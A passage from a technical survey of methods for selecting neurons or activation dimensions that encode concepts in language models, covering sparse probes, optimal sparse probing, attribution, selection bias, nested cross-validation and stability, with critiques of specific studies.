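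For example, in a simplified case with a single unit, the loss is ½(w − a)², where a is the weight the unit would have with no penalty. The L1 penalty moves the weight towards zero by λ and stops at zero. A squared penalty of (λ/2)w² only divides the weight by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.1, an unpenalised weight of 0.5 becomes 0.40 under L1 and about 0.45 under the squared penalty. An unpenalised weight of 0.05 becomes 0 under L1 and about 0.045 under the squared penalty.

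L1 also shrinks the weights it keeps, so researchers often refit a probe on the selected units. The number of units selected depends only indirectly on λ. To get exactly ten, a researcher either tries many values of λ or ranks the units by absolute weight and keeps the top ten.

Duplicates are where L1 is least reliable. If two near-identical units need a joint weight of 0.9, the L1 penalty is 0.9λ whether one unit takes all of it or they share it. Small differences between the copies then decide, and usually one of them gets everything. The dense probe's squared penalty makes copies share the weight instead, and elastic net adds it to the L1 penalty:

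loss + λ₁ Σ<sub>j</sub> |w<sub>j</sub>| + λ₂ Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>²

Combining L1 and L2 penalties still removes weak units, but it tends to keep or drop highly correlated units as a group. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) describes the combination as a trade-off between finding focused neurons with L1 and finding groups of correlated neurons with L2. The groups help someone who wants every unit related to a concept. But each member of a large group has only a small weight, so ranking units by weight and keeping the top few can lose the entire group.

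Dalvi and colleagues' *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* ranks neurons using elastic net. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) also uses it, and selects neurons by their share of the total weight. It tunes the two penalties to separate useful neurons from useless ones without losing much accuracy. To do this, it compares the classifier's accuracy using only the top neurons to its accuracy using only the bottom neurons, and its accuracy with the current penalties to its accuracy with none.

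*How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) used elastic net to select 500 of the 9,984 neurons in BERT, an older language model, and retrained the probe on those alone. Its accuracy at labelling parts of speech fell only from 96.2% to 95.9%. On a control task, where a probe can succeed only by memorising arbitrary labels, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 64%. The smaller probe was less able to memorise, so its success on the real task is better evidence of what BERT encodes than the success of the probe trained on all the neurons. These results don't show that a different 500 neurons would have done worse.

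L1 weights can also determine how many units each layer contributes. *SPIN* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fits one L1 probe per layer, divides each absolute weight by the layer's total, and keeps the units with the largest shares until those shares add up to at least a threshold. If the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.6, the layer contributes two units. A final classifier then uses the selected units from every layer. On film reviews, this method raised the accuracy of GPT2-XL, another older model, from 91.9% to 94.9%. But the baseline read only the last layer, so the gain may come from reading more layers rather than from selecting units within them. Selecting units separately in each layer also does not remove duplicates in neighbouring layers.

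### Shrinking the set in stages

Adaptive thresholding, one of two methods that Gurnee and colleagues added to the existing ones, works as follows:

1. Keep the units with the largest mean difference.
2. Fit a logistic probe with an elastic-net penalty to them.
3. Keep the units with the largest absolute weights, down to the next size on a fixed schedule.
4. Refit on those units and repeat until one is left.

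RFE ranks units by squared weight, which gives the same order as the absolute weight used in adaptive thresholding. The two methods would be identical if they used the same classifier and removed one unit at a time. In practice, adaptive thresholding starts from a filtered set of units, removes more units at a time, and changes its penalty during the process.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, gives the schedule in the official code, starting from 64 candidates: 64, 32, 16, 12, 10, 8, and then one fewer at a time. This takes 13 fits, compared with 64 if units were removed singly throughout. The schedule resembles the compromise Guyon and colleagues recommended for genes. The penalty gets stronger as the set shrinks, and L1's share of it rises from 10% at 64 units to about 67% at 8 and 90% at 1.

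As with RFE, removing many units in one step can drop every copy of a strong signal. The risk is probably greatest at the start, when the penalty is mostly L2 and the method discards half the units at a time.

### Searching for the best set

Gurnee and colleagues' other addition, optimal sparse probing (OSP), looks for the k units whose best linear classifier has the lowest training loss. Baker writes the problem as

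minimise over w and b: Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub> max(0, 1 − y<sub>i</sub>(w·x<sub>i</sub> + b)) + (1/2ρ) Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>²

subject to at most k weights being non-zero. The first term is the hinge loss used in SVMs. It is zero for an example that lies on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in size, and it grows in a straight line from there. The constants c<sub>i</sub> give both classes equal influence, and a smaller ρ means a heavier penalty on large weights.

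Only the limit of k units makes the problem hard. Once the units are fixed, the problem is an ordinary SVM, which is quick to fit. Let s be a list of ones and zeros that marks which units are in the set, and let L(s) be the lowest loss that any classifier on that set can reach. The solver has to find the s with the smallest L(s) without fitting an SVM to every possible set.

Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, solve this with cutting planes, which are inequalities that rule out many sets at once. Fitting the SVM to a set s gives every training example a weight a<sub>i</sub>, which is zero except for the support vectors. For each unit, in the set or not, the solver computes u<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>ij</sub>, which measures how well the unit's activations line up with the labels on those difficult examples. Then for every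 other set s′,

L(s′) ≥ L(s) − (ρ/2) Σ<sub>j</sub> (s′<sub>j</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>) u<sub>j</sub>²

A single fit therefore puts a floor under the loss of every set the solver has not yet tried. The search goes like this:

1. Fit an SVM to a starting set and compute its inequality.
2. Find the set of k units with the lowest floor, given all the inequalities so far.
3. Fit an SVM to that set and add its inequality to the list.
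4. Stop when the lowest floor reaches the best loss found, because no other set can then do better.

Step 2 is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it gets slower as the number of possible sets grows. Fifty candidate units allow 19,600 sets of three but 537 million sets of eight, and 1,024 candidates allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ sets of eight. Near-duplicate units make it harder to prove that a set is optimal, because swapping one for another hardly changes the loss and the solver has to rule out many near-ties.

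Gurnee and colleagues therefore gave OSP only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference, limited k to 8 and stopped each run after 60 seconds. At larger k, runs often reached the time limit, and the solver returned the best set it had found without a proof that it was optimal. They often had to increase the squared penalty to make the solver finish sooner. This helps because ρ multiplies the possible improvement in the inequality, so a small ρ gives tighter floors.

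"Optimal" thus means the lowest penalised training loss among 50 neurons that a filter picked. The filter would have excluded unit B in the example above. The lowest training loss also does not guarantee the best performance on new examples. On the leukaemia data described earlier, an exhaustive search for gene pairs overfitted more than RFE did.

Bertsimas and colleagues report that their algorithm solved far larger problems, with tens of thousands of examples and features, within minutes. On gene data, their two sparse classifiers used 50 and 30 genes, while L1 used 171 for similar accuracy. On simulated data, the algorithm found exactly the right features, but only above a certain number of examples. With fewer, it was slow and found the wrong ones. Under their assumptions, the number of examples needed to choose k features from p candidates is at most proportional to k·log(p − k), a bound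 that grows much faster with k than with p. Gurnee and colleagues also had to solve the problem for over a hundred concepts in every layer of seven models, which left about a minute for each run.

### What the 2023 study found

The seven models were from the Pythia family and ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts fell into ten groups, including natural languages, programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. For every combination of model, layer and concept, the researchers first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference, or 50 for OSP. They then fitted a new logistic probe to the k neurons each method chose and measured F1 on held-out examples. The scores below are averages over models and concepts, using the best layer in each case.

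| Method | F1, 1 neuron | F1, 4 neurons | F1, 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 ranking | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| OSP | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

With eight neurons, the best and worst selection methods differ by only 0.02. The L1 ranking is the worst at picking one neuron and the best at picking eight, probably because its weights reflect what each neuron adds to the others, which matters more in a larger set. OSP is never clearly ahead, despite its guarantee. The researchers left adaptive thresholding out of this comparison but used it to track scores as they reduced the number of neurons from 256 to one.

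Random neurons did surprisingly well, although their score may be inflated if they too came from the 1,024 that had passed the filter. Choosing the best layer by held-out score also makes every method's figures slightly too high. Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for comparing many set sizes, and OSP when a formal guarantee is worth the computing time.

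The single neurons the researchers examined closely are more informative than the averages. The Go neuron in the billion-parameter model is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Another neuron responds to US patent documents. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised its prediction loss on French text by 8% and left other languages almost unaffected. In the largest model, zeroing a French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. For facts about people, zeroing single neurons had very little effect on the model's answers. The researchers suggest that these neurons merely respond to a fact computed earlier, or that other neurons compensate when one is zeroed.

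A high-scoring neuron could also be matched to the wrong concept. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles made up less than half of all the places where it was active. The rest were section titles. Random negative examples contain few section titles, so these false positives barely lowered the score. Most neurons that seemed to detect athletes in a particular sport responded to anything about that sport, and the apparent ice-hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

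Reading a neuron's strongest examples was also an unreliable check. In the smallest model, one neuron looked like a detector of "prime factors" but was also active on many unrelated phrases. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were pieces of German words beginning "Schönhe", so a researcher who read only the top 20 would have labeled it as something else.

Precision and recall helped show how a neuron's concept differed from the label. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label. One neuron, for example, was active on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions. The reverse suggests something narrower. Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, but not for every concept. The researchers think that a large model may split a general neuron into several specific ones, such as neurons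 for the different reasons a word is in capitals. A one-neuron probe would then do worse on the larger model, even though that model represents the concept in more detail.

Baker has since tested Gurnee and colleagues' own two methods, adaptive thresholding and OSP, on a task that uses the selected features to remove objects from generated images, not just to predict concepts. The candidates were SAE features of an image generator, SDXL-Turbo, and the concepts were 20 kinds of object, such as cats and towers. Baker scored each method by averaging how often the target object vanished and how often other objects survived. When the strength of the change to the features was set automatically, adaptive thresholding and OSP both scored 0.830. Baker's own method, which filters the features and then searches for the smallest set with nearly full probe accuracy, scored 0.833.

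When Baker tuned the strength on generated images instead, the scores were 0.845 for adaptive thresholding, 0.804 for OSP and 0.911 for the new method. All experiments used a single random seed and results differed widely between objects, so small gaps mean little. Still, there is no sign that the optimal classifier picks better features to edit. The highest score, 0.960, came from a method that chose its number of features by their effect on the generated images.

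### Choosing by effect on the output

Attribution methods select units by how much they affect the network's behaviour, and they don't need a probe. Arora and colleagues chose their subject-verb agreement neurons this way. They measured the model's behaviour as a difference in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. After "The parents", for instance, the measure m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

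The method compares pairs of sentences such as x, "The parents", and x′, "The parent". For a unit v whose activation changes by Δv = v(x) − v(x′), its attribution under integrated gradients is approximately

Δv · (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> ∂m/∂v, evaluated at v(x′) + (t/T)Δv for t = 1, …, T

A unit's attribution is the change in its activation times the average slope of the output with respect to that activation. The slope is averaged because it can change along the way. The researchers used T = 10, which takes ten backward passes through the network. They averaged the attributions over 300 sentence pairs and kept the k units with the highest averages.

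A faster method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It treats each nonlinear operation as linear, with coefficients fixed at their values for the current input, and multiplies Δv by the slope in this simplified network. To test a set of neurons, the researchers ran the original network with the activation of each neuron outside the set replaced by its average, and measured how much of the logit difference survived. About 200 MLP neurons chosen with RelP were enough for almost perfect results.

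Ranking units by attribution can give a very different order from ranking them with a probe. Suppose a unit's activation changes by 4 between singular and plural subjects, but the output doesn't depend on it. A probe can predict the subject's number perfectly from this unit, but the unit's attribution is zero. Another unit's activation might change by only 0.1, but if the output has a slope of 10 with respect to that activation, the unit's attribution is 1. Noise from other words could still make it almost useless to a probe.

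In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues considered gradient-based and intervention-based methods too slow or too coarse to locate individual neurons in large models. RelP largely solves the speed problem, since one backward pass gives the attributions of all neurons.

The output measure is the harder requirement to meet. For subject-verb agreement, a researcher can compare the right verb form with the wrong one, and Arora and colleagues measured the difference between two forms even when they did not use matched sentences. Deception has no such pair of words. A researcher could measure the model's preference for a false answer over a true one, but units that handle the answer's topic or format would also affect that preference. Attribution can also miss duplicate units. If either of two units is enough to produce an output, changing one while the other stays active makes no difference, so both get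 an attribution near zero.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it optimises | Cost | Near-duplicate units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, F-statistic | Separation of the class means, one unit at a time | One pass over the table | Keeps or drops them together |
| Mutual information | Information about the label, one unit at a time | About 100 times the cost of mean difference in the 2023 study | Keeps or drops them together |
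| L1 penalty | Training loss plus the sum of absolute weights | One fit for each penalty strength | Usually keeps one, by small accidents of the data |
| Elastic net | Training loss plus both penalties | One fit for each pair of penalty strengths | Tends to keep the group, with a small weight for each |
| RFE | Smallest estimated rise in loss at each removal | Up to one fit per unit | Drops copies one at a time, but may keep two of a strong signal |
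| Adaptive thresholding | Largest weights at each stage | 13 fits from 64 units | Like RFE, but may lose a whole group in a large step |
| OSP | Lowest penalised training loss for k units | Often over a minute per set size, even with 50 candidates | Keeps a copy only if no other unit lowers the loss more |
| Attribution | Estimated effect on a chosen output | One backward pass per example with RelP, ten with integrated gradients | Scores each copy separately, and may miss both if either is enough |

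## Why few labels and many units produce false findings

Every selection method described so far returns a set of units whatever labels it receives. If a researcher labelled 100 texts by coin toss, RFE would still rank the units, and the top ones would often separate heads from tails almost perfectly on those texts. The same can happen with real labels for a concept the network doesn't represent. How good such a meaningless result looks depends mainly on the number of labelled texts and candidate units, and simple calculations can roughly estimate it.

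### How many labellings a probe can fit

In 1965 Thomas Cover, an information theorist, counted the ways of labelling a set of points that a linear classifier can reproduce without error. Here the points are n texts, and their coordinates are the activations of p units. The points must be in general position, which roughly means that they have no accidental alignments, such as three points on one line. The number of labellings that a linear probe can then separate is

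C(n, p) = 2 Σ<sub>k=0…p</sub> (n−1 choose k)

out of 2ⁿ in total, where (n−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n−1. With one unit and three texts, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings. In the two exceptions, the middle text has a different label from both its neighbours, and no single threshold can isolate it.

With 100 texts and 99 units, the sum includes every term and comes to 2¹⁰⁰, the number of possible labellings. So with 99 or more units, every labelling of those texts has a probe that fits it perfectly. Fifty units can separate exactly half of all labellings of 102 texts. The share of labellings that can be separated rises sharply with the number of units. For 100 texts, it is about 3.5% with 40 units and almost 99% with 60.

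A residual layer has thousands of dimensions and a typical dataset has a few hundred texts, so a perfect score on the training texts is no evidence that the network represents the concept. Cover counted the labellings that some choice of weights can fit. His result doesn't imply that the probe will fail on new texts, because a penalised probe that could have fitted noise may still have found a real signal.

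Using a small set of units does not by itself prevent false findings. Ten units fixed in advance would perfectly separate 100 coin-toss labels with a probability of only about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. But 10,000 units contain about 3 × 10³³ possible sets of ten, so on average about 8 × 10¹⁶ of them separate the random labels perfectly. Even for sets of six, the average is above one. RFE examines very few of these sets, but it uses the labels to search for ones that fit. A perfect fit with ten units is therefore strong evidence if the researcher fixed the units beforehand, but almost none if the same texts guided the choice.

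### The best of 10,000 useless units

Filters have the same problem, even though they score each unit separately. Suppose a researcher has 50 positive and 50 negative texts and 10,000 units that have nothing to do with the concept. A useless unit has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but its value on any particular sample varies by chance. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative texts, the standard deviation is

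√[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊n₋)] = √(101 / 30,000) ≈ 0.058

A single useless unit will therefore rarely score above 0.62. But the most extreme score among 10,000 independent useless units is typically about four standard deviations from 0.5, at either 0.73 or the equally informative 0.27. The table shows the typical best score, counting both directions, for other numbers of texts and units.

| Texts per class | Best of 1,000 useless units | Best of 10,000 | Best of 131,072 |
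|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The number of labeled texts affects the best chance score much more than the number of units does. Going from 10,000 units to the 131,072 residual dimensions of a 32-layer model raises the score by about 0.03, while using ten times as many texts lowers it from 0.73 to 0.57. Real units are correlated, so 10,000 of them behave like a smaller number of independent units, and their best chance score is somewhat lower than it would be if all 10,000 were independent.

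A researcher can correct for the number of units tested with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 50 texts per class and 10,000 units, a unit would then need an AUROC of about 0.76 to count as significant. This works for a filter that tests each unit separately, but not for the score of a probe that combines several selected units, which can be much higher. Even if none of the 10,000 units carried information about the concept, the ten most extreme would each have an AUROC of around 0.70. If those ten are independent and their activations roughly follow a bell curve, a probe that adds them up with the right signs would reach about 0.95 on the same 100 texts, but only 0.5 on new texts.

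### Selection bias

Researchers usually cross-validate a probe instead of scoring it on its own training texts. Selection bias arises when they cross-validate only the final step, training the probe. For example, a researcher might choose ten units using all 100 texts, then split the texts into ten folds and train the probe on nine at a time. The ten held-out texts don't affect the probe's weights, but the researcher has already used them to choose the units. Any useless unit was chosen because its activations happened to differ between the classes across all 100 texts, including those ten. The held-out texts therefore share this chance difference, and the probe seems to generalise.

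Zhang and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They generated 100 samples with 1,000 features each, drew every value from the same random distribution, and assigned the samples to two fake classes. No method can predict such classes better than chance, so the correct error rate is about 50%. When they selected features recursively on all the samples and cross-validated only the classifier, the error fell as low as 2.5%. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, without the held-out samples, the error was always around 50% for every selection and classification method they used.

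Ambroise and McLachlan exposed this error in the gene-expression literature in 2002. According to their abstract, it arises when researchers test a classifier on samples that helped to select its genes, or cross-validate it without selecting the genes again at each stage. The original RFE study made this error. According to Zhang and colleagues, it ranked the genes once, using all the samples, before cross-validating. This probably helps to explain its near-perfect leave-one-out results on the leukaemia data. The problem does not affect its errors on the 34 separate leukaemia patients.

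Researchers were slow to heed the warning. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* calls the bias well known but cites nine publications whose results were still affected by it. It also refers readers to an erratum by Guyon.

*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* (Su, Hong and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes this severe bias from a milder one. In the milder case, the researcher generates candidate sets from the training samples alone but picks the best set using the validation samples. That set's validation score is too high because its lead over the other sets on those samples is partly due to chance.

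Even the milder bias can be large. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples and 6,000 features, with no real difference between the two classes. In one experiment they used an SVM with three features, and correctly chose those features again each time they left out a sample. They used all the data only to choose two of the SVM's settings, by trying a grid of values and keeping the pair with the lowest cross-validated error. That was enough to bring the cross-validated error below 30% on 38% of the datasets, although the resulting classifiers did no better than chance on new samples.

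Their other experiment more closely resembles choosing how many units to keep. They used a shrunken centroids classifier, which has one setting that controls how many genes it uses. Tuning that setting by ten-fold cross-validation gave an error below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets.

### Layers, tokens and set sizes

Researchers have more to tune in a probe study than in a gene study, because they can take activations from many layers and token positions. Suppose a researcher tries 32 layers, three token positions and eight set sizes, and reports the best accuracy among the 768 combinations on 100 held-out texts. A useless probe has an expected accuracy of 0.5 on those texts, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 768 unrelated useless probes would typically reach about 0.66. Probes from neighbouring layers or for similar set sizes make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure would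 be lower, but still above 0.5.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, allows for this selection effect when interpreting results. The study used a model's hidden state just before it answered a factual question to predict, among other things, whether the answer would be correct. It compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines that used only the question. Kazei points out that taking the maximum over 29 correlated layers gives the hidden state a slight advantage even if it contains no signal, so margins within a couple of percentage points of zero may be due to selection. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the margin was only 2.4 points for predicting correctness. It was 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, which is harder to attribute to selection.

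The study avoids the more severe bias by fitting every preparatory step on the training folds alone. These steps include standardising the activations and reducing them to 16 combined dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. The reduction also limits what the probe can fit, because a probe on 16 fixed dimensions can separate only a negligible share of the possible labellings of the 549 refusals and wrong answers.

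Choosing a classifier is also a form of selection. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* compares ten classification methods on gene data and treats picking the best one afterwards as a source of bias separate from tuning each method.

Researchers who avoid the severe bias may still leave some of the milder one. In *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification*, Ceccarelli, d'Acierno and Facchiano (2009) classified 216 blood samples as coming from ovarian cancer patients or controls. They extracted features afresh in each fold, using a method that ignores the labels, and reached an average accuracy of 98.2%. But they chose the values of four settings that gave the best cross-validated accuracy on the same samples. This probably inflated the reported accuracy only slightly, because accuracy hardly changed over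 a wide range of settings.

### A procedure that avoids the bias

The remedy is to treat everything that uses the labels as part of training. For a search for concept-encoding units, the procedure is as follows:

1. Before any selection, set aside a test set. Put all variants of one prompt on the same side of the split.
2. Divide the remaining texts into outer folds, again keeping variants together.
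3. For each outer fold, use only the other folds to standardise the activations and select units. Run a second, inner cross-validation within those folds to choose the layer, token position, penalty and set size.
4. Train the probe with these choices and score it on the held-out outer fold. Average the scores over the outer folds.
5. Shuffle the labels and repeat steps 2 to 4. Do this many times, and count how often shuffled labels score as well as the real ones.
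6. Run the selection once on all the texts outside the test set. Score the resulting probe on the test set, once.

Steps 2 to 4 are nested cross-validation. In Varma and Simon's simulations, it gave error estimates very close to those on independent samples, both for random data and for data with ten informative genes out of 6,000. The idea is older than their paper. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* identifies it with what the statistician Stone had called "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice", and credits Varma and Simon with showing how large the bias can be without it.

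Ambroise and McLachlan recommend ten-fold cross-validation over leaving out one sample at a time. Whatever the number of folds, the result depends partly on which texts end up in which fold. *Estimating misclassification error* describes repeating the procedure 10 to 30 times with different splits as the accepted practice, and notes that the estimates vary especially widely when there are more variables than samples. Averaging over splits reduces that variation but can't make up for having too few prompts.

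Keeping variants in the same fold matters because language-model datasets often contain many versions of the same prompt. Suppose a dataset has 20 questions with ten paraphrases each, and all paraphrases of a question have the same label. If the researcher splits the 200 texts at random into ten folds, about eight of the nine other paraphrases of a held-out text will be in the training data. A probe can then predict the text's label from units that identify the question, such as units that respond to its topic. If the paraphrases produce nearly identical activations, the dataset effectively contains about 20 points, and by Cover's count 19 units are enough to fit any labelling of 20 points.

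Another limit of nested cross-validation is that the average over the outer folds describes how well the whole procedure finds sets of units that predict the concept, not how well a particular list predicts it. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains that a cross-validated error is an estimate for the algorithm that builds the model, not for any specific model. Only the untouched test set in step 6 scores the final list. If the researcher sees that score, changes the layer and tries again, the test set has become part of the selection.

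Step 5 is a permutation test, which shows what the whole procedure can achieve when the labels mean nothing. If m of B shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (m + 1) / (B + 1)

so 199 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.005. The selection has to be part of every rerun. If the researcher kept the chosen units and shuffled the labels only for the final probe, those units would fit the real labels better than the shuffled ones, even if they were useless. Zhang and colleagues' fake classes show the same principle: a pipeline free of selection bias should score at chance on labels that mean nothing.

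The shuffle must also match how the texts are grouped. If every variant of a prompt has the same label, the researcher should shuffle labels between prompts, not between texts. If each prompt has an honest and a deceptive version, the researcher should swap the two labels in about half of the pairs, chosen at random. Even then, the test rules out only chance. If deceptive answers tend to be longer, shuffling breaks the labels' connection with length as well as with deception, so units that track length will pass.

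The computation is manageable. With the halving schedule described earlier, RFE on 10,000 units takes fewer than 50 fits. With five outer and five inner folds, the procedure runs RFE 30 times, so one score takes at most 1,500 fits, and 199 shuffles bring the total to about 300,000. Searching several layers multiplies that total, but the later fits in each run involve few units, and the network only has to produce the activations once.

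### A case with 107 of 5,376 dimensions

*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) documents each step of its feature selection in unusual detail. Aviss modified Gemma 3 27B, an open language model, to run between one and four passes for each token before it outputs anything. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, extra passes corrected some answers and made others wrong. Aviss trained a small nonlinear probe to detect when the model should stop because its answer was right but one more pass would make it wrong. The probe reads all 5,376 residual dimensions at layer 15 for the first token of the response.

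The training data consisted of 357 readings from 121 of the 198 questions. Of these, 68 readings, from 48 questions, were labeled "must halt", and the rest were labeled "safe". Using the probe to set the number of passes raised accuracy on the 198 questions from 51.0% to 59.1%, and no correct answer became wrong through further passes. But the 198 questions include all the training questions, so this result can't show that the probe works on new ones.

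Aviss left out each of the 48 must-halt questions in turn, together with all its readings, and retrained the nonlinear probe on the full hidden state. This probe classified 29 of the 48 questions correctly, while a linear probe restricted to 107 dimensions classified 39 correctly. Aviss concludes that these dimensions contain a real feature that a linear probe can read more accurately than the nonlinear probe can from the full hidden state.

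The 48 questions helped to choose the 107 dimensions. Aviss first ranked all 5,376 dimensions by their weights in the probe trained on all 357 readings, and found that the top 761 were the fewest that reproduced that probe's exact result on the 198 questions. Aviss then removed these dimensions one at a time, starting with the least important, and restored a dimension only if removing it changed that result. The remaining 107 were the fixed input to the linear probe in the leave-one-out test. That probe was trained without the left-out question each time, but the question had already affected both the ranking and the pruning.

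This is the severe form of selection bias. The rise from 29 to 39 is not evidence that the smaller set detects the signal better, because useless dimensions chosen in this way could also have produced a rise. If Aviss had redone the ranking and pruning for each left-out question, without using that question, 39 of 48 would be good evidence that the procedure finds small sets that work on new questions. That score still would not show that these particular 107 dimensions matter, because each repetition could have ended with a different list.

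Part of the rise may come from probes halting more often, which raises their scores because every left-out question was a must-halt question. Aviss allows for this by comparing the nonlinear probe's score with its overall halting rate, which was 37% of the 357 readings. If the paper's p-value of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the linear probe comes from the same kind of test, it implies a halting rate of about 53%. In that case, subtracting each probe's halting rate from its score reduces the linear probe's lead from 21 percentage points to about 5.

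The nonlinear probe's 29 of 48 is the better evidence because it does not depend on the choice of dimensions, though it does depend on the choice of layer. Aviss tried eight layers and chose layer 15 partly because its leave-one-out result was significant. Aviss reports that test for four of the layers, and multiplying the p-value of 0.00094 by four still leaves it below 0.004.

The halting rate is a more serious problem. The 37% comes from readings the probe had trained on, and the probe may halt more often on unfamiliar questions. Training gave the two classes equal weight, and the probe halted whenever it estimated the probability of "must halt" at more than 0.3, so a probe that had learned nothing useful could easily halt half the time. At that rate, it would get at least 29 of the 48 questions right about one time in ten. Holding safe questions out of training as well would have measured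 the rate directly. Aviss presents the experiment as a feasibility study on one benchmark and leaves validation on a large held-out set to future work.

Aviss also uses Cover's result to argue that the probe could not have memorised the 48 questions, but the argument does not hold because the limit applies only to the probe's output layer. That layer has ten inputs, so it can fit every labelling of at most 11 points in general position. But the inputs are combinations of 5,376 activations, and the probe learned those combinations from the same labels. Aviss acknowledges this but says the probe behaves almost linearly. Even a fully linear probe on 5,376 dimensions can fit any labelling of 357 points in general position.

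The paper's argument that 107 dimensions are too few for memorisation has a similar weakness, because the labels were used to choose those dimensions from 5,376, and there are more than 10²²⁶ ways to choose 107. The argument would be good if the set had been fixed in advance, since 107 dimensions would then separate random labels on 357 independent readings with a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

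## Why repeated selections pick different units

Feature selection can pick very different units in different folds of a nested cross-validation, even when the probes trained on those units score almost equally well. Stability is how closely the selected sets agree when a researcher repeats the selection on resampled data. It matters mainly for the claim that these units, rather than others, carry the concept.

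### How equally good sets come to differ

Many different weightings give a classifier nearly the same scores, and therefore nearly the same loss. If two units have almost the same activation on every text, moving weight from one to the other changes the scores very little. In a linear regression on two standardised units with no penalty, a correlation of r between the units multiplies the standard error of each weight by 1/√(1 − r²), which is about 7 at r = 0.99. The data still determine the sum of the two weights about as precisely as the weight of one unit used alone, but selection methods rank units by their individual weights, which are much less certain. A penalty reduces the variation in the weights, but small differences still determine the ranking, as with the copied units described earlier.

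Unrelated units can also swap ranks if they are about equally informative. Suppose the class means of unit A truly differ by 1.00 standard deviations and those of unit B by 0.95. With 100 texts per class, the standard error of each measured difference is about 0.14, and B ranks above A in about 40% of samples. With 10,000 texts per class, that happens in fewer than 1%. A few hundred texts are therefore too few to reliably rank the many units near the cutoff.

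RFE makes the disagreement worse because it never restores a unit it has removed. If two runs remove different copies of a signal in the first round, they fit their next classifiers to different sets of units, and their later rankings may diverge too.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of units that two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

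J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. Two sets of 50 units that share 25 have an index of 25/75, or 0.33, so a value that looks low can mean that half of each set recurs. For more than two sets, researchers average the index over all pairs.

Whether an overlap is impressive depends on what chance would produce. Two random sets of 50 from 10,000 units share 50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25 units on average, and about 78% of such pairs share none. Sharing 25 is then strong evidence of agreement. But two random sets of 5,000 from the same 10,000 units share 2,500 on average, which also gives a Jaccard index of 0.33. A corrected measure subtracts the chance overlap:

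(r − k²/p) / (k − k²/p)

where r is the number of shared units, k the size of each set and p the number of candidates. It equals 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical sets. The two sets of 50 score 0.50 and the two sets of 5,000 score 0. If the sets have different sizes k₁ and k₂, the chance overlap is k₁k₂/p and the largest possible overlap is the size of the smaller set.

Unlike these measures, which describe whole sets, selection frequency describes single units. Researchers have used it to audit the neurons in *H-Neurons*. To compute it, a researcher draws many bootstrap resamples, each made by picking n texts at random with replacement from the original n, so some texts appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. The researcher reruns the entire selection on each resample and records the share of runs that select each unit. Variants of one prompt have to stay together,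 as in cross-validation.

An uninformative unit can still be selected often. Every resample comes from the same texts, so a unit that separated the classes by chance in the original sample will tend to separate them in the resamples too.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), in *Stability Selection*, turned selection frequencies into a rule with a limit on false findings. The researcher draws a random half of the texts, runs the selection until it has q units, and repeats this about 100 times. The final set contains the units whose frequency reaches a cutoff π. If V is the number of useless units in that set, its expected value satisfies

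E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 10,000 units, q = 50 and π = 0.8, the bound is 2,500/6,000, or about 0.42, so the final set would contain less than one useless unit on average.

The proof gets around the problem of reused texts by considering halves that have no text in common:

1. On a single half, the method selects any given useless unit with a probability of at most q/p.
2. Two halves with no shared texts are independent, so the method selects the unit on both with a probability of at most (q/p)².
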